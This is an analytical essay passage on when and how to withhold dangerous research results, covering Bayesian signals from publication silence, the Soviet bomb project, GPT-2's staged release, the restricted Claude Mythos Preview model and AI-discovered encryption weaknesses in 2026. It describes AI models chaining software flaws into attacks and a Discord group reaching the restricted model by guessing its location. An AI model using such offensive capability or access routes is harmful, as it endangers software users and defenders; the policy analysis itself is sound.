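The first warning is safe but achieves almost nothing, because a bank that reviews its checks may conclude that they are fine. The second works mainly because it recommends a specific precaution that protects customers whichever product their bank uses. Naming the product therefore adds fairly little protection, but it tells fraudsters which banks to call during the three months before the fix.

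The developer should therefore publish the second warning and share the product's name privately. A leak would spoil this plan, and Anthropic's briefings about Mythos did leak. If a leak did as much damage as naming the product in public, the private message would still be worth sending as long as the chance of a leak was below about 26%. The developer can reduce that chance by telling the maker first and the banks only when they have something to install. It could also write "more than half" instead of "62%", which would alarm a bank's directors about as much and give competitors a less precise target.

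The developer should name the product publicly once the fix is available, because any bank that missed the private message will then need to know. The developer might have to name it earlier if the maker refused to act or could not say which banks were its customers. On these estimates, naming the product immediately would be best only if doing so cut fraudsters' success by more than about 63%.

The choice also depends on whether the banks can call customers back. If they couldn't, and the second warning cut success by only 5%, expected harm would rise by about 5%. In that case, the developer should brief the banks and their regulator privately, and publish the figure once they can act on it.

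## How to withhold a result without advertising it

In the bank example, the developer published a success rate but did not name the weakest product in its public warning. A fraudster who read the warning carefully could still guess that one product was weaker than the others and start looking for it. Withholding information usually leaves a clue that it exists, and some methods leave a much bigger clue than others.

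### What an outsider can infer

A publisher with a dangerous result has four main options:

| Option | What outsiders learn at once | What they may work out |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Nothing, unless they expected to hear something | That a project has succeeded or become secret, if publications stop |
| Announce that something is withheld | That the result exists and that experts consider it powerful | Roughly how it works, from the publisher's earlier research |
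| Publish with redactions | The general finding | Which step matters most, from what is missing |
| Release in stages | The result, its strength and a rough timetable | Who has early access, and could be persuaded or robbed |

Announcing that a result is being withheld reveals a lot for little benefit. Competitors and attackers learn that the result is possible and powerful, but defenders get nothing to work with. The announcement also encourages people to guess the missing details, as happened in 2026 with rumours about withheld cryptography results. The best justification for announcing is accountability, because outsiders can't question a decision they don't know about.

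Redactions can mark the most valuable part of a paper. Lewis and colleagues compared a harmful project to a puzzle whose hardest piece is the most hazardous, and readers can identify that piece from a conspicuous gap in the methods section. A shorter paper that makes sense without the missing step reveals less.

People can infer less from a publisher's silence if it often leaves harmless work unpublished too. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has made a dangerous discovery, which the laboratory would certainly keep secret. The laboratory publishes 90% of its harmless work in that area within a year. If a year passes without a paper, the competitor should raise the estimate to 53%. If the laboratory normally published only half of its harmless work within that time, the same silence would raise the estimate to only 18%.

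A publisher that wants its silence to reveal little must often stay silent about harmless results too. Suppose it always withholds dangerous discoveries, and let s be the chance that it is silent when it has none. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, its silence multiplies the odds that it has a dangerous discovery by 1/s, so a larger s means that silence reveals less.

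### Flyorov's letter to Stalin

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover two years earlier that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, inferred that there was a secret project. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, he reached this correct conclusion after noticing that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that if the West built a bomb first, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of having abandoned the work.

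The silence was revealing because it was unusual. Physicists had published eagerly on fission since its discovery in 1938, but according to Boris Dyakov's 2013 history for the Ioffe Institute in St Petersburg, open papers on uranium disappeared from the middle of 1940. A busy field is very unlikely to run out of results all at once, so s was close to zero.

It is much less clear that the letter changed anything. The museum's profile says nobody knows whether Stalin saw it. Dyakov reports that one of Flyorov's letters reached Sergei Kaftanov, the government's representative for science, and dates the first official decisions to May 1942. In June a commission recalled Flyorov and other physicists from the army. The timing is consistent with officials heeding Flyorov, but they also had better information from spies.

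In October 1941, a Soviet agent passed on a British report, the MAUD report, which concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, Holloway explains that Moscow did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching, and the secret-police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a study of the bomb in September 1942, after intelligence about German work also arrived.

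Even then the Soviet bomb project stayed small. In May 1945 its leaders were asking for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory. Stalin turned it into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people. Proof that the bomb worked had far more effect than a physicist's inference from missing papers, or even a stolen report.

Some papers that physicists did publish helped the Soviet Union more directly. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Britain, published a method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material an explosive chain reaction needs. He later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. According to Holloway, two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the paper to estimate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. Western physicists were probably right to stop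 publishing, even though their silence gave Flyorov a clue, and stopping earlier would have helped more.

German physicists seem to have drawn no such conclusion from the silence. At the end of the war Britain interned several of them in a bugged country house, where Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was atomic. He may have seen few American journals, or suspected a project but not expected it to succeed. But people retell Flyorov's story because he noticed the gap, so it doesn't show how often other physicists missed it.

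### When hiding something makes people look for it

The Streisand effect takes its name from the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a website. Before the lawsuit, the photograph had been downloaded six times, twice by her lawyers. More than 400,000 people visited the site in the following month.

William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) studied the effects of China's sudden block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They collected posts tagged with a location in mainland China and found that the number of people in their sample posting each day fell from an average of 6,368 to 3,376. The 53% who remained must have been using a virtual private network (VPN) or similar tool to get around the block. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth.

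With those tools, people could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts in the sample increased more than sixfold on the day of the block, and politically sensitive Wikipedia pages in Chinese received about 160,000 extra views. Most of the new Twitter users followed entertainers or athletes, not activists. Hobbs and Roberts called this a *gateway effect* and distinguished it from a Streisand effect, because interest in Instagram didn't grow. The government got roughly what it wanted with Instagram, but the block weakened its control over access to other sites.

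They expected gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they have lost, and they are unlikely to be punished for getting around it. By contrast, China had slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014. In an interview published by Stanford CIS, Roberts said that visible censorship signals that a government has something to hide, whereas small inconveniences can work well because most internet users are impatient.

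Other studies suggest that people's response to a restriction depends on how visible it is and how easily they can get around it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for evading censorship and found that access alone produced little demand for foreign political news. In Saudi Arabia, Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) found that imprisoning well-known critics silenced most of them but drew public attention to them and their causes. Uttara Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that loans of banned books at American libraries rose by about 12% compared with similar unbanned books.

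The book bans are the clearest example of the Streisand effect among the three, probably because a ban in one school district publicizes a book while leaving it available almost everywhere else. Instagram, by contrast, became harder to reach everywhere in mainland China. The effect of withholding an AI tool therefore depends largely on whether people who become curious about it can get it anyway. Suppose withholding doubles the number of people who want a dangerous tool. If only one in 50 of them can get it, the number of users still falls by 96%, but if half of them can recreate it at home, the number doesn't fall at all.

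A model that runs only on its developer's computers is more like the first case, and a simple trick for misusing a public model is more like the second. An idea that people can understand from one sentence is even harder to protect.

All these examples also have a selection problem, because they include only secrets that came out. Suppose 1,000 organizations hide something. 20 attempts backfire in public, another 20 succeed but come to light years later, and the other 960 are never discovered. A historian would find 40 cases and conclude that hiding things backfires half the time, when the true rate is 2%. Hobbs and Roberts avoided part of this problem by measuring how users behaved instead of collecting stories, but they still studied a block that millions of people had noticed.

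Archives can reveal some of the missing cases in which secrecy worked. Holloway found no evidence that the design of the American hydrogen bomb leaked to the Soviet Union after the spy Klaus Fuchs left Los Alamos, and the early ideas that Fuchs did report turned out to be misleading. Soviet scientists apparently worked out a similar design by themselves, and the Soviet Union tested it in 1955. A fair count of secrets should include cases like this, in which secrecy seems to have held but the delay was still short.

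### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI published a research paper and a much smaller version, but held back the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

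News coverage focused on OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. The Guardian reported in its headline that the fake-text generator "may be too dangerous to release", and similar headlines appeared around the world. Many researchers objected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, seeking publicity, or keeping academics from studying the model.

OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months, while others trained models of their own:

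| 2019 | Released by OpenAI | Work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI describe Grover, a model as large as GPT-2 that cost about $25,000 to train |
| June | | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announces that he has trained a copy of the full model |
| August | 774 million | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, release their own copy, using about $50,000 of computing |
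| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | |

Leahy planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 in July, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others about the example it would set. The copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original. He later co-founded Conjecture, the company with three levels of secrecy. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so most groups that could have released a copy by then had chosen not to.

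Gokaslan and Cohen probably would not have made their copy if OpenAI had released the original. They wanted to show that people without a large laboratory could replicate the model, and argued that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. Their copy became public about two and a half months before OpenAI's full model, and so apparently shortened the delay that withholding the model was meant to create.

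But the warning of danger didn't necessarily cause the wider work on large language models. Google had released BERT, a different kind of language model, openly and without such a warning in 2018, and by July 2019 Facebook had trained an improved version with much more data. In August Nvidia announced an 8.3-billion-parameter model based on GPT-2's design, partly to demonstrate its chips. Large companies were copying and extending impressive results whether or not anybody had called them dangerous. OpenAI's paper also described GPT-2's design and showed that performance improved with size, which was more useful to these companies than the warning that the model might be misused.

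The delay allowed some useful research. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and a survey by Cornell University researchers had found that readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. Withholding the last stage for longer would have done very little to protect people. However, nobody could have made that comparison in February, and misuse of a text generator is hard to detect.

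OpenAI announced that its model was powerful and published most of the method for building it. Withholding the model then gave little protection, because two graduates could recreate it for $50,000. A quieter release of the small model, with a plain statement that larger versions would follow after testing, would probably have brought the same safety benefits and fewer headlines.

### Claude Mythos Preview

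Anthropic had much less control over when the public heard about Mythos. Fortune first reported the model's existence after finding details in a database that Anthropic had accidentally left open to the public, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). News of Anthropic's private briefings to officials followed. By the official announcement on 7 April 2026, Anthropic could no longer realistically stay silent.

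Anthropic announced that it would not make the model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Instead, it would give selected organizations access through a programme called *Project Glasswing* (2026), so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. In an extract from the announcement that Willison reproduced, the company predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely.

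#### What Anthropic published

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview but described it at length. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that its 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, was the company's first for a model that customers could not buy. On the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". They described an attack on a web browser in which Mythos combined four separate flaws. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

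In terms of the ladder of specificity, Anthropic published measured capabilities and some description of method. Security teams could use this to judge how urgently to act. A competitor or a hostile state could learn from it that a general-purpose model could now do such work, and which kinds of attack to test first.

People disagree about how much of this was new. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In June he told a congressional subcommittee that the latest models' abilities followed a long-standing trend (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%.

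Meserole similarly argued that anyone who had followed the use of AI to find software flaws could have expected a model that found many more than earlier systems had. In 2024, an AI agent found and fixed a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, during a US government competition. In 2025, a team at Berkeley used AI to find 15 previously unknown flaws in public software, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20.

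The trend is a good reason to think the announcement revealed less than its coverage suggested, but it isn't conclusive. With a score of 93%, Mythos failed about half as many tasks as the forecast implied and roughly a third as many as the other leading models. Programming tests also don't measure whether a model can carry out an attack. In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues) called Mythos a "step-change" in that respect. The researchers had worried most about its ability to turn flaws into building blocks for attacks and combine those into complete attacks.

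The UK's AI Security Institute took a position between the two. Its evaluation, which OODA Loop reposted as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that Mythos was a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, whereas the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks. The institute was independent of Anthropic and the Forum, which both had some stake in their own descriptions, and its account fits all the figures.

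Leading laboratories therefore probably learned little about programming from the announcement, and somewhat more about complete attacks. Other people learned much more. Meserole conceded that policymakers knew relatively little about the trend, and many less skilled attackers presumably knew no more.

#### Unauthorized access and rival models

Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Members reportedly kept using the model for about two weeks, but not for cyberattacks.

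According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a contractor's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He gave no evidence, though it is reasonable to assume that a capable intelligence agency would try.

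Lindner's stronger point was that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak was nearly inevitable even if almost all of them were careful. In June Anthropic added to the risk by inviting about 150 more organizations to join the original 50 or so.

The wider access also brought large benefits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone had found and patched 271 in its Firefox browser. The total overstates the immediate improvement, because a flaw remains a risk until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. But defenders could not have done this work with only a general warning that AI was becoming good at hacking.

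Anthropic's lead was short. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meserole reports that a version of GPT-5.5 solved one of the institute's complex simulated networks and, across a range of tasks, had the highest success rate for the amount of text it processed. It was clearly close to Mythos, though these results don't prove that it matched Mythos at everything.

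The announcement is very unlikely to have caused this, because three weeks is too short to plan, train and test a new leading model. OpenAI must have been building GPT-5.5 already, and Axios had reported in March that such models were coming. But a slower competitor that had neglected cybersecurity might have changed its training plans after reading the model card. The results would have appeared months later and been hard to distinguish from the general trend.

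Limiting access seems to have been a good decision, mainly because it gave defenders a head start on a capability that others were about to have. Anthropic's presentation of the model is easier to criticize. Altman was a competitor when he called it "fear-based marketing", but Anthropic could have recruited the same partners without making the model sound so extraordinary. It would have had to give them some evidence, but it could have sent them most of the 244 pages privately. The argument for publishing those pages is that outsiders would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's account of why it was restricting the model.

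In October Anthropic moved to a more routine arrangement, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including future ones. The original Glasswing partners move to a level called Specialized Access. With a standing system like this, Anthropic could restrict its next model without making news.

### Curiosity and ordinary interest

Withholding a model attracts unwanted interest from people who become curious only because they can't have it. Other people who follow the coverage want the model for what it can do, and would want it just as much if anyone could buy it, so their interest isn't a drawback of withholding.

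The Discord group shows how hard it is to tell whether a restriction created interest in a model or the interest already existed. The group's intrusion could not have happened without a restriction to break. But people who go to this much trouble to try a new model would probably have tried it on the first day of a normal release, along with millions of others, so the intrusion does not prove a Streisand effect. The restriction may have made them keener, but it still greatly reduced the number of users.

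OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is a similar case. It gave Gokaslan and Cohen a reason to train a copy, which was available in August 2019. But if OpenAI had released the original, anyone who wanted to misuse it could have downloaded it six months earlier. Replications show that withholding a model doesn't reliably prevent access to its capabilities. To show that withholding backfired, we would need to find people who misused a copy but would have ignored an ordinary release.

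A better test would compare two models with similar abilities but different publicity. GPT-5.5 and Mythos are candidates, since they performed similarly on some tests within weeks of each other. Researchers could compare how often people on criminal forums discussed each model, tried to buy access to it, or looked for ways around its restrictions. The comparison would be imperfect because Mythos came first and Anthropic and OpenAI have different customers.

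Curiosity about a forbidden object should fade once the restriction ends and anyone can have it, whereas practical interest should grow because people can finally use it. To help tell them apart, a developer could also record searches, access requests and attempted intrusions for a month before and after a general release. It would have to expect a brief surge of ordinary users on the first day.

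A randomized experiment could isolate the effect of the explanation a company gives for withholding a tool. Researchers could show security professionals the same description of an invented tool and vary only the last sentence, which would say that the tool was unavailable because it was unfinished, because the company did not release internal tools, or because it was too dangerous. Suppose 6% of those given the "internal tools" explanation tried to find out more, compared with 9% of those told the tool was too dangerous. A third of the interest in the "dangerous" version would then be due to the company's explanation. The experiment couldn't include criminals, but it would at least show whether a dull explanation attracts fewer people.

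### Choices that lower the signal

The most reliable method is to adopt a rule before there is anything to hide and apply it to harmless results as well. A laboratory could hold every paper in a sensitive area for six months, so that nobody could infer anything from a shorter silence. It could also leave a random third of its harmless results unpublished. In the earlier example, silence would then raise a competitor's estimate from 10% to 25% instead of 53%. But other researchers would lose that third of the harmless work, so the uniform delay is usually better unless the laboratory expects to keep a secret for years. MIRI's policy of keeping most results private by default also made its silence less informative, although MIRI adopted the policy mainly for other reasons.

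A laboratory that already publishes a lot should avoid stopping suddenly. If it can keep releasing harmless work on the same subject, by the same people and at roughly the same rate, a modern Flyorov will have no gap to notice. It should not fill the gap with false results, because other researchers would build on them and nobody who found out would trust its later warnings.

Staff need to give the same answer to every question about unreleased work, such as "we don't discuss research before publication", even when there is no secret. An employee who denies nine rumours and refuses to comment on the tenth has confirmed the tenth. Job advertisements, missing conference speakers and sudden changes to staff web pages can also give a secret away.

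A substitute helps if people will miss what is withheld. Hobbs and Roberts thought their gateway effect was strongest when a blocked service was hard to replace. A developer can release a model that lacks the dangerous skill but does most of what ordinary customers want, and offer a routine application process to professionals who need more. People who still keep trying to get the withheld skill are more likely to have bad intentions, which also makes them easier to watch.

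Researchers often want credit for a discovery they can't publish. They can post a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document that doesn't reveal the contents but lets the author prove later that the document existed when the hash was posted. However, a single, isolated hash reveals that something is being held back. A laboratory can avoid this by posting a hash every Friday, whether the document describes a breakthrough or a budget meeting.

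Withholding results quietly makes it easier to hide misconduct as well as danger, so someone outside the laboratory should be able to check its decisions. Every quarter, the laboratory could give an independent reviewer a list of all its unpublished results, including the dull ones. Because these meetings would be routine, the reviewer could question a decision to withhold a result without alerting others that something had happened.

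Any of these measures can fail, as happened to Anthropic before April 2026. When a laboratory decides to withhold a result, it should write a short statement that tells defenders what to do and leaves out how impressive the result is. If the secret gets out, the laboratory can publish the statement within hours, before other people's guesses dominate the coverage.

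## Warning governments and the public in stages: the encryption weaknesses of 2026

In 2026, unreleased AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government privately, consulted it on what to disclose, and then supported a public warning that left out the technical details. Only months earlier, Anthropic had published a different weakness in full.

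*Public-key encryption* lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up a private connection. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse without a secret key. Older schemes still in wide use include RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which depends on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer would break both, but nobody has built one. *Post-quantum encryption* runs on ordinary computers and is based on problems that should also be hard for quantum computers, many of them involving regular grids of points called lattices. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines as late as 2035 for adopting them, according to *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026).

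### A weakness in a scheme nobody used

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An international team designed it to resist quantum computers, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. NIST was considering it as a future standard.

On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos had found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack. Finding a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK was expected to take about 2^64 operations. The new attack needed 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

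Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and gave the US government and companies in the industry advance copies of its research. In July it released a full paper with working demonstration code. Wetmore (2026) confirms in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process.

Full publication was easy to justify because HAWK had no users to attack, while defenders needed the details. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, explains that doubling the size of HAWK's keys could repair it in theory but would remove the efficiency that was the reason for using it. The designers needed to know how large the weakness was to weigh this trade-off. Green also notes that anyone could check the attack by running the code. Another result that Anthropic published that day, on a deliberately weakened version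 of the common cipher AES, could not be checked this way, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

The HAWK paper still created an attention hazard, because any state or company with a strong model could learn from it that looking for weaknesses in encryption could succeed, and roughly what it would cost. Green added that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools, which suggests that researchers had missed other weaknesses too. Anthropic wrote that many ciphers in use might have important flaws that AI would soon find. This warning was useful to attackers, but it also gave the owners of those ciphers a reason to check them before attackers did.

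Anthropic ended its post by asking how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with an immediate real-world impact. The question may already have been less hypothetical than it sounded. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted on LessWrong, AI companies and the Trump administration began talking privately about encryption that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The agencies they told included the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones.

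### From missing papers to rumours about RSA

On 6 October OpenAI released a batch of 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) called that day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. The batch included no cryptography, and in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, Birch (2026) wondered whether this was a clue, much as Flyorov had wondered about the American physics journals. Birch asked why the owner of an AI that could break important encryption would tell anyone.

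The gap was modest evidence that OpenAI was hiding a dangerous result. An observer who had put the chance of this at 10%, and who thought that one in five batches from a laboratory with nothing to hide would also contain no cryptography, should have raised the estimate to about 36%. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, agreed that the gap was evidence but not proof, and argued for doubt on the grounds that proving a theorem everyone already believes does not break encryption, because an attack requires a new idea. The HAWK result had already weakened this argument, since a thorough search with old ideas had been enough.

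Observers who suspected that the industry was keeping a secret were right, but that secret may not explain the gap in OpenAI's batch. The New York Times later reported that Anthropic had known about a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated it in November. If those dates are correct, OpenAI was not hiding that weakness on 6 October. It may have been hiding something else or simply have decided to keep cryptography out of the release.

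The rumours grew quickly in November. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026), researchers met privately at MIT to discuss work Anthropic had shared with them. Aaronson then wrote on his blog that the laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some would break encryption already in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early alarm came from people misreading that post.

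Aaronson tried to correct them on 27 November in *Every call* (2026), an imaginary telephone conversation with a financial journalist. He said he knew that a major theoretical result was coming and that it posed no imminent danger to encryption in use. He had also heard many rumours of more dangerous discoveries, but could neither confirm nor dismiss them.

That weekend Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, posted a link to a statement by 21 cryptography experts before they had published it. Elon Musk said he too had heard that an AI laboratory might have broken RSA-2048, a standard form of RSA. On Monday, 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that it was examining the claim, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026).

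The result Aaronson knew about came out that day in papers from Anthropic, which described a theoretical weakness in some lattice-based encryption, the family to which much post-quantum encryption belongs. Exploiting it would take a quantum computer far larger than anyone can build. Charles Hoskinson, one of the outside experts Anthropic had briefed, had posted a cryptographic hash of a paper's title so that he could later prove he had known about it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reports that somebody used AI models to guess the title by trying plausible versions until one matched. A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text exactly, so anyone who uses one to claim credit for a secret should add a long random string to the text before hashing it.

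### The official warning

On 2 December, the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, and urged organizations to move to post-quantum standards. In a second statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said that recent advances in AI did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's advice. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed and added, "No, we can’t give you all the details yet."

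Many people assumed the NSA was reacting to the lattice papers. On 3 December, the Financial Times reported that unpublished findings had prompted the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed this two days later in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), saying their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name any algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

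On 7 December The New York Times identified the affected encryption as elliptic-curve cryptography. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, the newspaper reported that the weakness affected only a "weaker version", but that the threat was more than theoretical and did not depend on a quantum computer. The companies had been deliberately vague about the algorithm, which became public two days after their statement and five days after the NSA's.

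### Conflicting accounts of a pause

The New York Times was the first to report, on 3 December, that the NSA had asked for a pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the report at that point. Reports over the next five days added details that do not entirely agree. Tangermann's article and *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) include the NSA's response. Of the 7 December accounts, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes furthest.

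| Date | Account | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December | The New York Times, as summarized by Faisal | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic, weeks earlier, to stop and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with it |
| 5 December | Joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security; they mention no pause |
| 6 December | VandeHei | The administration asked the companies to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did |
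| 7 December | Mowshowitz, citing Reuters for the first point | All three companies paused; Anthropic had done so for two months |
| 7 December | The NSA to The New York Times, as reported by Tangermann | The agency denied "slowing down advances in technology" and said it was collaborating with the laboratories |
| 8 December | Barrett | The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause |

These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The NSA could have asked most researchers to stop while a small supervised team continued. Officials might sincerely call that collaboration, while a company might call it a pause. The agency's statement to The New York Times doesn't deny making such a request, since the agency could stop one kind of research and still let technology as a whole advance. Barrett's summary suggests a more direct denial a day later.

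The dates are harder to reconcile. Two months before 7 December was early October, but Faisal's summary says the NSA made its request "in recent weeks". Anthropic may have stopped on its own before the request, or one of the dates may be wrong. OpenAI also can't have stopped completely in October if it replicated the elliptic-curve result in November.

### Why the later findings stayed secret

Unlike HAWK, the affected encryption was already in use. This mattered because HAWK's designers could withdraw it immediately, whereas replacing a scheme used in browsers, banking apps and messaging services takes years. A published method would have helped attackers throughout that time. On the ladder of specificity, Anthropic released a working artefact for HAWK, but in December the companies and the NSA revealed little more than the affected domain.

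Most defenders also did not need to know the method. The official advice was to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards, whether their systems used RSA or elliptic curves. The companies said these standards rely on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. A vague warning can work well when one remedy covers every weakness it might refer to.

The case for hiding the algorithm's name is weaker than the case for hiding the method. By 5 December attackers knew that the weakness was mathematical, that it affected encryption in use, and that switching to post-quantum standards would fix it. That left RSA and elliptic curves as the main candidates. An attacker who examined them one at a time in random order would examine 1.5 on average to find the right one, so learning the name would save about a third of the work. A well-funded state could examine both at once, so learning the name would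 save it hardly any time.

The name could have helped some defenders. If the weakness affects only one version of elliptic-curve cryptography, organizations that use that version should replace it first, and a few might be able to switch to a stronger version before they could complete a full migration. Organizations that already use stronger versions could spend longer testing their new systems. The NSA could have told the makers of affected products privately, and perhaps it did, but private warnings would not reach everyone who had built the weak version into their own software.

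On balance, withholding the method was clearly right. Withholding the name was reasonable for a short period, to give large companies time to check their systems, but withholding it for a year would be hard to defend.

### What the warning gave defenders and attackers

The NSA had already been urging organizations to prepare for quantum computers. The new information was that the danger no longer depended entirely on a machine that might be many years away. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson, who had said for months that preparation was urgent, wrote in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) that the NSA had now given the point its most prominent attention yet. That attention was probably more useful to defenders than another technical fact. A security manager who had failed to get money for a migration due in 2035 could now show the board a government warning and the names of eight large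 companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up their own migrations. They now aimed to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected, with critical systems done sooner. This made their warning more credible, because moving early is expensive. It also gave other organizations a date to compare with their own.

Early migration helps protect data that must stay secret for a long time. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they could. A medical record sent in 2026 that must stay private for ten years is at risk if anybody learns to decrypt it before 2036. Migration can protect records sent afterwards, but not those an adversary has already copied. The warning may even have encouraged adversaries to copy more while weakly protected data was still available.

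The warning mainly gave attackers evidence that a search was likely to be worth its cost. Suppose a search costs $20 million, success would be worth $200 million, and a foreign laboratory had put the chance of success at 5%. The expected return was $10 million, less than the cost, so the laboratory would not have searched. If the warning raised its estimate to 50%, the expected return would be $100 million. Officials strengthened the evidence by vouching for it. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The same assurance probably persuaded some defenders who would otherwise have dismissed the warning as marketing by AI companies.

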